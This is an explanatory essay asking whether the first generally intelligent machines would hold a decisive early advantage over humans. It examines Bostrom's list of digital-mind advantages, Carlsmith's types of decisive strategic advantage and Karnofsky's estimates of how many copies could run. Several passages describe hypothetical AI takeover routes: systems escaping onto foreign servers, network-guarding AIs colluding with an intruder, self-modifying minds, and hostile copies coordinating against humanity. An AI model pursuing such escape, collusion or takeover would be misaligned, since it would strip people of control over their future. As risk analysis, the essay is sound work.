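# Would the first generally intelligent machines hold a decisive early advantage over humans?

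## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

A generally intelligent machine, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is one that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a human can. Researchers have predicted such machines since the 1940s and have long disagreed about what would happen when the first ones arrived. One of the most widespread answers appeared for years in Wikipedia's article on superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds), and other sites copied it. It said that the first AGIs would "immediately hold an enormous advantage" over humans. The advantage would lie in perfect recall, knowledge and multitasking, and it might let the machines displace humans.

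The article credited this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book supports some of it. It lists ten advantages open to digital minds, meaning minds that run as software, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* gives the full list. Bostrom notes that people can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at once, and he expects that machines could hold more, store more and retrieve it faster. He also imagines a billion copies of one program pooling their databases every hour, so that each copy has whatever any of them has learned. The list doesn't name perfect recall or multitasking, though larger memories and many copies come close.

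The bigger difference is in the timing. Bostrom describes advantages that digital minds could eventually have, and he is careful about what he claims for early ones. In the same passage he grants that the brain's computing power still compared well with that of digital computers in 2014, and he says that the first software emulations of human brains could not swap memories in the way he describes. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, reads him as holding that AI will "ultimately" have "enormous" advantages. The word "enormous" is Bostrom's, but he does not say "immediately" in the pages where he sets out these advantages.

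The idea that such advantages lead to displacement is older than Bostrom's book. In 1999 the roboticist Kevin Warwick told Salon that computers already surpassed people in calculation, speed, memory and logic, and asked in what ways the human brain would stay ahead. The Independent reported his view that a machine might one day displace its human masters. But even Warwick expected a delay, saying that machines that equalled us would become more intelligent "in years to come". The stronger claim could still be true, but it needs its own argument, because Bostrom's list covers the advantages machines could eventually have.

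### Two meanings of "human-level"

Whether the first AGI would be ahead of humans from the start depends a good deal on what counts as an AGI. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online discussion of Bostrom's book, distinguished two meanings of the term in *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014).

Under the stricter definition, a machine is human-level when it is at least as good as a human at every mental skill. Machines improve at different skills at different rates, so by the time the weakest skill reaches human level, many others will be far beyond it. The first machine to qualify would therefore look "very super-human" in practice, and its early lead over humans follows almost directly from the definition.

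On the looser meaning, the machine is competitive with a human overall but has some superhuman talents and lacks some skills. It would probably lead in recall or knowledge, but we can conclude less from that lead because the missing skills may be the ones that matter. For example, a system might be able to cite every reported court case but be unable to tell when a witness is lying. A law firm might well pay more for it than for a junior lawyer, but it would be a poor candidate for running the firm. Grace prefers the stricter meaning, partly because the looser one is hard to pin down. A company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, but that doesn't make the microscope an AGI.

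But the strict meaning also has a drawback. It puts the arrival of AGI late, after people have lived with machines that are brilliant at some things and bad at others. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls these "savant" systems, a category that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses. Humans facing the first strict AGI would therefore already have savants working for them, which narrows the gap. A late arrival wouldn't make the earlier period safe, since, as one participant in Grace's group pointed out, a system with serious weaknesses relative to people could still be extremely dangerous.

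The claim also depends on cost. Grace distinguishes a machine that matches a human at any price from one that does so for what a human costs. An AGI that costs more to run than a team of experts would be a scientific landmark but would have little immediate effect on who holds power.

### From better to unbeatable

"Advantage" can mean at least three things, and people arguing about this subject often switch between them. A machine can be better than people at a task, as calculators have been at arithmetic for decades. It can have more power than any single person or firm, which requires money, access to other systems, or people who act on its instructions. Or it can be in a position to overcome everyone at once.

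In the interview *Kevin Warwick*, Warwick told Christopher that humans dominate the earth because of their intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it", so something more intelligent and more powerful would probably take over. That conclusion is hard to dispute, but only because he assumes the greater power. It is still an open question whether greater intelligence would bring that power with it.

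Two comments in Grace's reading group show how far apart the first and last conditions may be. The first commenter argued that a lone genius with limited resources is not very dangerous, and that people become dangerous when they form groups, draw on existing knowledge and coordinate. The second thought that even one very capable mind with alien values would be a real loss, but estimated that a mind with 0.001 percent of the world's productive capacity would make the world about 0.001 percent worse by human standards. If power is roughly proportional to productive capacity, a single AGI could not come close to displacing humanity, and the argument has to rest on there being many AGIs or on very fast growth.

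Bostrom calls the last condition a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which he defined as enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a technology provides a DSA depends on the circumstances, since one that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to withstand later attacks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a DSA somewhat more loosely, as the ability to kill or disempower all humans if the holder tries. He also cautions that there may be no sharp moment when a machine acquires one, only a series of systems with better and better odds of succeeding.

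Carlsmith distinguishes four types by how many AI agents are involved and whether they work together. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction.

| Type of DSA | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent could take over without help from any other | A system copies and improves itself until nobody can stop it |
| Coordination | Several agents could take over by working together, and they are able to do so | Systems that people use to guard computer networks join the intruder |
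| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose control if several agents sought power within a short period, even without a common plan | A war breaks out and many separate systems grab resources in the same weeks |
| Long-term correlation | The same holds over a long period | One system escapes onto servers abroad, another does so six months later, and humans never fully recover control |

Carlsmith counts copies of the same model as one agent if they work towards the same outcome in the world, so a million such copies acting together would be a unilateral case. Systems from rival companies would count as separate agents even if their goals happened to match.

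He thinks people can and should prevent a unilateral DSA by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system. But the most likely way to restrain a powerful AI is with other powerful AIs, and their combined strength might then exceed anything humans could muster. Cutting off communication between the systems would help against a coordinated takeover but would do little about a correlated one, in which the systems respond separately to the same opportunity. If the takeover unfolds over a longer period, though, humans have more time to notice each case and correct it.

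### The Decisive Advantage Thesis

In a 2013 post for IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, the legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher named the general claim the Decisive Advantage Thesis. It holds that future artificial intelligences could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over humans. He drew his evidence from a catalogue by the researcher Kaj Sotala, who defines an advantage as anything that may let digital minds accumulate more "optimization power" than people. Danaher was mainly interested in how the thesis is used, and he found it in two well-known arguments.

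The first is the argument for an intelligence explosion, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Suppose a machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. In Danaher's formal version, each generation creates a more intelligent successor, and the gap between generations widens until the process reaches some limit of intelligence or resources. The cycle starts only if the first machine is better than humans at the skills needed to design machines.

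The second argument ends in doom:

1. If something vastly more powerful than us has goals that conflict with ours, doom for us is likely to follow.
2. Any AI that exceeds human intelligence is likely to be vastly more powerful than us.
3. Any such AI is likely to have goals that conflict with ours.
4. So if such an AI arrives, doom is likely to follow.

The thesis supports the second premise. Without it, Danaher observes, a hostile machine would be no more worrying than a hostile human.

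"Decisive" means something different in each argument. An explosion requires a lead in AI research but not power over people, while doom requires that power, which a machine could have even if it were mediocre at AI research. Danaher judged the case for the thesis reasonably strong but its links to both arguments sketchy. He concluded that anyone who uses the thesis must show that the advantages are of the right kind to produce an explosion or a catastrophe. Advantages in recall, knowledge and multitasking are not automatically of that kind.

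Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk, appear to require much less. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that strong superiority on "one or two dimensions" may be enough for a decisive advantage. But their evidence is that human groups have repeatedly exploited small leads in science, technology and strategic planning, which are all leads of the right kind in Danaher's sense. A machine that remembers everything might plan better as a result, but the historical cases do not show that it would.

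### Four steps

For the first AGIs to displace humans by means of an early advantage, four things have to be true:

1. The machines are ahead of humans when they arrive.
2. Being ahead gives them power.
3. That power outweighs all humans together with the machines on the humans' side.
4. All of this happens before humans can respond.

A person can accept any of these steps and reject the next. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning, did roughly that in a 2015 remark that Brundage quotes. He thought AI research might hit a wall of growing complexity, leaving us with computers that are as smart as humans and have quick access to far more knowledge. But by then, he thought, individual humans might have access to that kind of knowledge too. He accepted much of the first step but denied that the lead would be worth much.

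The economist Robin Hanson objects to the third step. He argues that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, using many separate mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it and one project could not plausibly outgrow the rest of the world. Bostrom's reply depends on the fourth step and on the speed of takeoff, the period in which machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He does not rule out a slow takeoff, but he wants people to take a fast or moderate one seriously.

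All the steps must hold, so someone who gives each a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 24 percent chance. That figure is only an illustration, and it applies only to the first machines. If the chain fails because early AGIs are too few or too expensive, their successors may be numerous and cheap enough. The word "immediately" therefore matters, because Bostrom's claim about eventual machines can be right even if a claim about the first ones is wrong.

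### Ability, wish and the two kinds of displacement

The four steps leave out what the machines are trying to do. A DSA is an ability, and a system could have one without ever using it. Carlsmith cares about the ability itself because it changes what keeps people safe. Once a machine has a DSA, people can no longer rely on a takeover attempt failing and instead depend on the machine not making one.

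A machine's lead in knowledge or memory is not enough to show whether it would come into conflict with people, which is the subject of Danaher's third premise. Brundage describes two ideas from Bostrom that bear on this question. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a mind as able as Einstein's could in principle care only about counting blades of grass. The second is that many different goals would give a machine reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. If both are right, a machine could end up in conflict with people without starting out hostile.

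Displacement here means humans losing control of their future to machines. It can be forcible, with one system or a coalition taking over despite human resistance. That requires all four steps to hold. It can also be gradual, without any attack or any wish by the machines to rule. Companies, governments and armies might hand over one job after another because machines do the work more cheaply, until people have little economic or political power left.

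The gradual kind may not require the machines to be better than humans. Grace raises the case of AI systems that replace almost all human workers because they cost so much less, even though their work is often worse. In that case, lower cost replaces the mental lead in the first step. The fourth step also changes, since humans would have years to respond and the danger is that they would not. One critic of Carlsmith's framing expects growing AI capability to erode meaningful human control first, with any DSA coming later as a consequence.

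People can lose their work without losing control, however. Grace points out that almost everyone once worked in farming, so in that sense most people have already lost their jobs. Tractors took over the fieldwork, but people still owned the land, passed the laws and decided what to grow. Gradual displacement would require machines to take over much of that ownership and decision-making too.

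## The case from how digital minds are built

The definition of an AGI suggests that the first one would have an early lead over people at most things, and the differences between how computers and brains are built suggest where it would be ahead and by how much.

### The weakest skill sets the date

A machine meets the strict definition of an AGI only once its weakest skill is good enough. The invented scores below illustrate how its other skills might compare at that point, with 100 as the level of a capable human.

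| Skill | Machine that matches a human on average | Machine that matches a human at every skill |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 200 | 700 |
| Writing software | 120 | 450 |
| Planning a long project | 50 | 150 |
| Spotting a liar | 30 | 100 |
| Average | 100 | 350 |

The machine in the last column has only just become an AGI in the strict sense, but it already recalls facts seven times as well as a person and writes software more than four times as well. It developed that lead while it was still bad at spotting liars.

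The argument is much weaker under the looser definition. The machine in the middle column matches a human on average but plans only half as well, so it would lose a negotiation against a person even though it would win a quiz.

Scores like these imply more precise knowledge than anyone has. In *Superintelligence 5*, a later post for her reading group, Grace notes that it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of thinking by a number. We can easily picture someone remembering seven times as many facts, but not planning 1.5 times as well.

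The argument also works only if machines improve unevenly. If every skill reached human level at the same time, the first strict AGI would be about as capable as an ordinary person and have no lead. The history of AI suggests that progress is uneven. *Superintelligence Reading Group* summarises Bostrom's account of that history, in which board games turned out to be easy for machines although people find them demanding, while identifying objects, which people find easy, turned out to be hard.

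Which humans set the standard also matters. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre objects that "human-level" doesn't specify which people or which skills. He reserves the term AGI for a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above top human capability. A machine that met this definition would beat most people even at its worst skill, but it would also arrive later than one held to a lower standard.

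Some skills leave little room to improve on human performance. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), an essay for AI Impacts, Grace points out that no machine can win at tic-tac-toe more often than a good human player, and that chaos probably stops any forecaster from predicting the weather much further ahead than we already do. She guesses that the skills that matter have a lot of room above human level, but doesn't think this is obvious. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, gives a reason to agree with her. It argues that evolution could not plan ahead and that humans are the first generally intelligent design that worked, so it would be a coincidence if that design were also close to the best one.

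### Fast parts and slow thoughts

In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom compares the speed of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor ticks about two billion times a second, ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while machines can send them as light, at 300 million metres a second. Signal speed also limits size. If a signal must cross the system and return within a hundredth of a second, a brain can't be more than about 60 centimetres wide, but a computer could be the size of a dwarf planet.

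Even a small difference in speed would be valuable if it carried over to thinking. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, calculates that a mind 10 percent faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of extra thinking each year. He also describes a loop in which fast digital researchers design faster computers, run on them and design the next generation sooner. The loop continues until a physical limit slows it, such as the time needed to build the computers.

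But a processor's clock speed doesn't measure how fast it thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares try to allow for this on the If Anyone Builds It website by supposing that a thousand transistor operations do the work of one neuron operation. A chip that switches a billion times a second would then still be about ten thousand times as fast as a neuron that fires a hundred times a second.

For the AI systems people use, that allowance is far too small. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* considers a language model, which writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token requires about 100 layers of calculation, and each layer includes at least two large matrix multiplications that must happen one after the other. On an A100, an Nvidia chip for AI, each multiplication takes about 100 microseconds when the chip is used efficiently. Two hundred of them take 20 milliseconds,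 which allows 50 tokens a second. At the A100's clock speed, that is about 28 million ticks per token.

The chip can work on many requests during the same 20 milliseconds, but within a single chain of reasoning it must finish each word before starting the next. A commenter on the post estimates that 50 tokens a second is roughly 20 words a second, compared with about one word a second for a fast typist. By that measure, the machine has a real lead over a human writer, but it is about 20 times as fast, far less than ten million times.

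The A100 was already an old chip when the post appeared, and better hardware can shorten the delay. A commenter who works on AI chips estimated that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in the network could run a million times faster than a brain. For GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon. Another participant doubted that such a machine could sustain that speed, because signals would take time to cross it. AISafety.info claims that a computer could think a million times faster than we do, but only if it applied a million times the computing power per second. An AGI's owners would therefore have to pay for more computing power to make it think faster.

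The first generally intelligent machines could be slower than a person, or as fast as a person but extremely expensive, if they follow the pattern of chess computers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played chess about as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion, but it needed a supercomputer. Chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only with orders of magnitude more thinking time than the humans had.

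### Many processors and Amdahl's law

Computers have lately gained power mostly by adding parallel processors. Sotala thinks an AGI could use this parallel power as something like a larger working memory, following more lines of thought at once and weighing more considerations before each decision. He notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, which suggests that extra parallel power could make a mind more intelligent in general.

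Bostrom likewise expects that a larger working memory would let a machine immediately grasp relationships that people must work out step by step, though he warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's. A larger brain is clearly not enough for greater intelligence, since a sperm whale's is about five times the size of ours. Bengio, in the remark that Brundage quotes, suggests that whales and elephants may have hit the same wall of complexity that he thinks could stop AI research.

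Parallel power is also less useful than speed. Grace writes in *Superintelligence 5* that a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit faster than one. Ten people can help more when a job divides well, but they lose some time communicating.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel on n processors, the job speeds up by a factor of

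1/((1−f) + f/n)

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 95 of those hours are work that many processors can share, so f is 0.95. With 1,000 processors, those 95 hours shrink to about six minutes. The other five hours don't shrink, because each step has to wait for the one before. The job now takes 5.1 hours, so it runs about 20 times as fast. Going from 1,000 processors to a million would save less than six more minutes.

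The same arithmetic applies to a machine that thinks quickly in a world that doesn't speed up with it. Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent growing cells, running trials and waiting for regulators. If a machine does the thinking a thousand times faster, the four years shrink to a day and a half, but the other six remain, so the whole project goes less than twice as fast.

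In mathematics, by contrast, almost all of the work is thinking, so the gain could be very large. AI research is in between, because it happens on computers but depends on experiments that take time to run. An early lead would therefore show up first in work that depends little on the outside world.

Sotala also reports a reply to Amdahl from another computer scientist, John Gustafson, who observed that in practice people with more processors take on larger problems, and that mostly the parallel part of the work grows. In the drug example, a company could use its six years to study thousands of candidate molecules instead of ten. It would probably find a better drug, but no sooner, which would help little in a race. A more capable machine might also need fewer trials to get the same answer. That would shorten the six years themselves, which Amdahl's formula treats as fixed.

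### Copies that learn from one another

A person needs two or three decades to grow up and train before doing productive work, and Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child to 18 in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000. Copying a digital mind takes only a file transfer and a computer to run the copy. The copy also starts with everything the original knew. Bostrom remarks that human babies are born without their parents' knowledge.

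After that, the copies could keep sharing skills. Sotala imagines one mind mastering a skill and passing it to the others as a self-contained module, so that each skill has to be learned only once. This requires that a skill can be separated from the rest of the mind. In a person, speaking French depends on hearing, memory and a sense of what other people want, and nobody knows whether a machine's skills would be easier to separate.

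The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes how neural networks can share what they learn without separate modules. A network stores what it has learned in its weights and learns through small changes to them. Thousands of identical copies can each study different data, then share what they learned by averaging their changes.

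Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 in two copies of a model. Training on medical records would raise it by 0.04 in one copy, and training on contracts would lower it by 0.02 in the other. The average change is a rise of 0.01, so the weight becomes 0.51 in both. Repeating this many times for every weight gives each copy much of what both have learned, without anyone having to know what any particular weight does.

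People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. A student has to learn by imitating a teacher, which Hinton calls slow and painful. He told a panel at CBMM, a research centre at MIT, that he recognised the strength of digital models while thinking about how to make computing more energy-efficient. He was considering analogue hardware, which uses much less power but ties the knowledge to one particular machine, so the knowledge is lost when that machine fails.

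Hinton concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, because chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. This is good evidence that machines would have broader knowledge than people, but it doesn't show that they learn more from each example. A commenter on the clock-speed post observed that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, saw a lot of arithmetic in training and still couldn't do it reliably, even though addition follows a very simple rule.

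Copies of a model can share what they learn by averaging their weights, because each weight plays the same role in every copy. But Bostrom notes that minds storing knowledge in different formats couldn't easily swap it, so models from rival companies couldn't pool their learning this way.

Sharing weights also conflicts with learning while working. At the panel, Hinton described "fast weights", which change separately for each case a network handles. He said they bring little benefit on present hardware because chips are efficient when many cases run through the same weights at once. An AGI built like today's systems might therefore be very good at pooling knowledge during training but much worse at learning from its work as it goes.

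### Minds that rewrite themselves

People can do little to change how their brains work, whereas a digital mind with access to its own code could edit itself. Sotala describes a cautious way of doing this, in which the mind makes thousands of copies of itself, changes each one slightly, tests them over a long period and deletes the failures. Better algorithms can improve performance more than faster hardware does. In one production-planning benchmark he cites, performance improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from faster hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms.

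A digital mind might also build itself new parts. We recognise a face without effort because the brain has machinery for vision, but we have nothing similar for reading software. Sotala borrows from Yudkowsky the idea of a "codic cortex", which would let a mind see that two differently written programs do the same thing as easily as we see that a ball is blue in any light. Bostrom would add similar support for engineering and business strategy.

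Some of the gain would come from leaving out human weaknesses. When asked how much a company will grow in five years, most people answer an easier question, which is how fast it has grown so far. People also tend to believe whatever helps them win allies. Sotala suggests that an AGI might never have these biases. But he was writing in 2012, before developers trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which contains plenty of both biases, so a machine that learns from it could pick them up.

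A digital mind could also be built without the human tendency to lose motivation through boredom or fatigue. But if it could edit its own motives, it might make itself believe that it was achieving its goals when it wasn't, and then not want to fix the fault.

Sotala concludes that the advantages of digital minds depend on how fast hardware improves and how easily those minds can be modified.

| Advantage | Depends on hardware or gains from it | Relies on minds being easy to modify |
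|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | Yes | No |
| Parallel power and memory | Yes | Yes |
| New mental modules | Yes | Yes |
| Copying | Yes | No |
| Transfer of skills | No | Yes |
| Freedom from biases | Yes | Yes |

The entries on the right are the weak point for the first AGIs if developers build them the way they build AI now. Aguirre describes a modern system as mostly an enormous set of numbers that nobody can read, so neither its makers nor the system itself can simply look inside and correct a bad habit. AISafety.info acknowledges the difficulty but argues that some kinds of self-modification don't require such understanding, and that an AI might learn how it works or design a successor that is easier to understand. Both routes take time, so they are better evidence of an advantage for later machines than for the first ones. Copying and Hinton's way of pooling knowledge don't have this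 problem, so they are the best candidates for an immediate advantage.

The amount of hardware available when the first AGI arrives could matter just as much. If computers improve faster than AI software, there may already be far more computing power than the first AGI needs, which would let it run faster or in more copies right away. Sotala takes this possibility seriously, but he also describes the opposite one, in which digital minds stay fairly weak for a long time until a breakthrough in hardware or software suddenly makes them powerful. He says it is an open question how far any of the advantages could be realised.

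### The comparison with apes

A large mental lead can displace people only if it produces practical results, and the usual evidence that it would is our own history. A human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's and is wired somewhat differently. Bostrom argues that these minor changes had major consequences, as comparing human and ape technology shows, and that the far greater changes possible in machines will probably have even larger ones.

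Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, developed the comparison into what he calls the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Human intelligence lets us coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which gives us more control over the world than any other species has. Ngo argues that AI systems will eventually be better than us at the tasks through which we keep that control. If they also act on their own and pursue large-scale goals that conflict with ours, humanity could become only the second most powerful species on earth. Ngo acknowledges that the development of AI and the evolution of humans are not fully analogous. Like Bostrom, he writes "eventually", so he isn't claiming that the first AGI would have this power.

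Critics of the comparison reply that our individual brains did not make us dominant. In her AI Impacts essay, Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is less intelligent, but he has the discoveries of everyone who lived between them, along with banks, the internet and millions of people to trade with.

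Research on cultural evolution supports her. *Pathways to cultural adaptation* (2023) attributes much of our species' success to accumulated knowledge that is too extensive or complex for any one person to invent. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who relied on her own judgement might well skip a step that seemed pointless, so she is safer following the custom, even though no single person worked it out.

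Individual brains still matter, because a species needs a certain amount of intelligence before culture can accumulate. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) finds that learning from others doesn't take hold in populations whose members know too little, since their behaviour is too unreliable to be worth copying. Whether this holds for biological species still needs testing. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, put more weight on social life, arguing that teaching and accurate copying evolved because early hunter-gatherers moved between camps, divided up their work and cooperated with people outside their families. On either account, brains and culture needed each other, so we can't infer from the difference between humans and chimpanzees what a better brain would achieve alone.

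Our history also doesn't fit the word "immediately" well. People with brains about as large as ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed or built a city. If being smarter than other animals were enough, they should have taken over the planet much sooner.

But a machine might not have to wait, because it can start with our culture. Grace accepts that an AI system could get much of humanity's knowledge by reading the internet, and her best guess is that it would be better than people at extracting what it needs. It would miss some of what people learn by working together, and some of the knowledge that is built into a factory's design but not explained in any manual. Still, having read what Bob's whole society has written, it would start far ahead of Alice, so the culture reply is much weaker when applied to such a machine.

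Only the reply's point about scale holds up. Even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. A machine somewhat more intelligent than he was, with access to the same knowledge, would be an extraordinary colleague. To outdo the whole project, it would have to be far more intelligent than any human, or there would have to be a great many copies of it.

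## The case from the number of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later turned to AI risk, argued in 2022 that machines no cleverer than people could defeat humanity through numbers alone. In his scenario, there would soon be hundreds of millions of them.

He supposes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He takes its costs from a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain as a guide to how much computing power such a system would need. Training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the developer then uses the training computers to run copies, it gets

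10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky concludes that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and 5–10 percent of the world's working-age population. It is also only the starting population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research on running themselves more cheaply, so he thinks there could quickly be billions.

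Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the machines are hostile and work together, because he wants to show only that an attack could succeed. He replies briefly to people who expect rival AIs to keep one another in check and to people who would switch off the servers, but both replies depend on there being a very large number of machines.

He doesn't present his figures as a forecast. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of what the world produces in a year, so the scenario needs computing to become much cheaper.

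### The same sum for a language model

A model built like today's would come with far fewer copies. The estimate below is new and rough, though *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 analysis, uses the ratio of training costs to running costs as one of its five ways to estimate the first AGI population.

Let N be the number of weights the model uses for each token and D the number of tokens it trains on. Training takes about six operations per weight per token: two to predict the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Running the finished model takes only the first two. The computing power that went into training could therefore produce

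6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

The model's size cancels out because the computation needed to train a model and the computation needed to run it both grow in proportion to its size. If a model is trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a large recent model, the computers that trained it could produce 90 trillion tokens with the same amount of computation.

A worker who thinks at ten tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year produces 72 million tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses a similar rate in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025). It puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At 72 million tokens per worker-year, 90 trillion tokens equal 1.25 million worker-years, compared with the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer.

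If training took three months, the same chips could do all of this work in the next three months, which would be like employing five million people for that time. But the total depends heavily on how the developer trains the model and how the copies work.

| Change to the assumptions | Worker-years |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,250,000 |
| Reinforcement learning costs as much as the rest of training | 2,500,000 |
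| Reinforcement learning costs nine times as much as the rest | 12,500,000 |
| An hour of human work takes 100,000 tokens | 450,000 |
| An hour of human work takes 1 million tokens | 45,000 |
| Each copy keeps training while it works | 420,000 |
| All the work needs very long contexts | 31,000 |

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. This increases the computing power used in training but not the amount needed to produce each token, so it raises the number of copies. But developers also use it to teach models to reason at length before they answer, so each piece of work takes more tokens. On software tasks set by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, compared with only 36,000 in the basic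 sum.

A copy that kept learning from its work would need six operations per weight for each token instead of two. It would also lose some of the efficiency of running many requests through the same weights, which is the problem Hinton raised about fast weights.

Long contexts slow chips down for a different reason. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's stored record of the context so far, which can take longer than the calculations. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the same chips produce about 40 times fewer tokens when each request contains 128,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000. Agents working on large programs often need contexts that long.

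The effects of these changes multiply. If reinforcement learning doubled the compute needed for training, each hour of work took a million tokens and every context was very long, the training computers would provide only about 2,250 worker-years, or a year's work by the staff of a medium-sized company.

### Why Karnofsky's figure is so much larger

Karnofsky's copies work day and night, so his 10¹⁶ seconds come to about 1.4 billion working years of 2,000 hours each, about 1,100 times the basic estimate for a language model.

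The difference comes from the compute used in training, not the compute needed to run each copy. A model with 100 billion weights that produces ten tokens a second needs about 2 × 10¹² operations a second, fifty times fewer than one of Karnofsky's copies. But training it on 30 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 55,000 times fewer than he assumes.

The number of copies depends on how much experience the machine needs in training. At ten tokens a second, reading 30 trillion tokens nonstop would take about 95,000 years. By the same calculation, Karnofsky's machine needs about 100 million years of experience. There would be an enormous number of copies at the start if the machine were very hard to teach, but hardly any if it learned as efficiently as a child.

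So the estimates differ mainly in how much training they assume general intelligence takes. The number of copies would be closer to Karnofsky's estimate if developers reach general intelligence by adding huge amounts of reinforcement learning to models like today's, and further from it if they find a better learning method.

Even if the training chips could run only a few copies, the population might not stay small for long, because the developer could also use other chips. Some of Karnofsky's readers asked how a company that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run any copies. He answered that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it worked.

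### How many workers existing chips could run

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running its models, and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. That equals the output of 80 million people at the speed of human thought, or of 2.4 million to 24 million people at the token rates GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

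The interval is so wide partly because nobody knows how many tokens equal an hour of human thought. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers for the same chips. All these figures cover only tasks AI can already do, so they don't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million people.

The world's supply is larger. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 40 percent of global AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that, running an open model about as capable as GPT-5, these chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for very long ones. At the rates from METR's tasks, the lower figure would support between 2 million and 18 million workers at once. *Compute as People*, a personal newsletter post by Milkweed, estimates 8 million for all the world's chips, compared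 with a billion human knowledge workers.

Epoch expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. In three years it would grow about 40-fold, to between 70 million and 700 million workers. New chips could therefore run most of Karnofsky's population, even if the chips used for training could run only a small part of it.

But those chips would already be in use. By the rough measures Epoch could find, demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. The owner of an AGI would have to outbid other users, and at first it probably could. Epoch calculates that a debugging task costs $50 to $100 when a person does it and $1 to $10 with GPT-5. But as millions of copies offered the same service, its price would fall and the price of chips would rise. The copies' earnings would then buy fewer new copies than Karnofsky's story suggests, at least until chip factories caught up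 with demand.

### A country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work for weeks on its own. Its developer could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be only a year or two away.

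He imagines 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027 and asks what a national security adviser should fear. He thinks they would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if they chose to.

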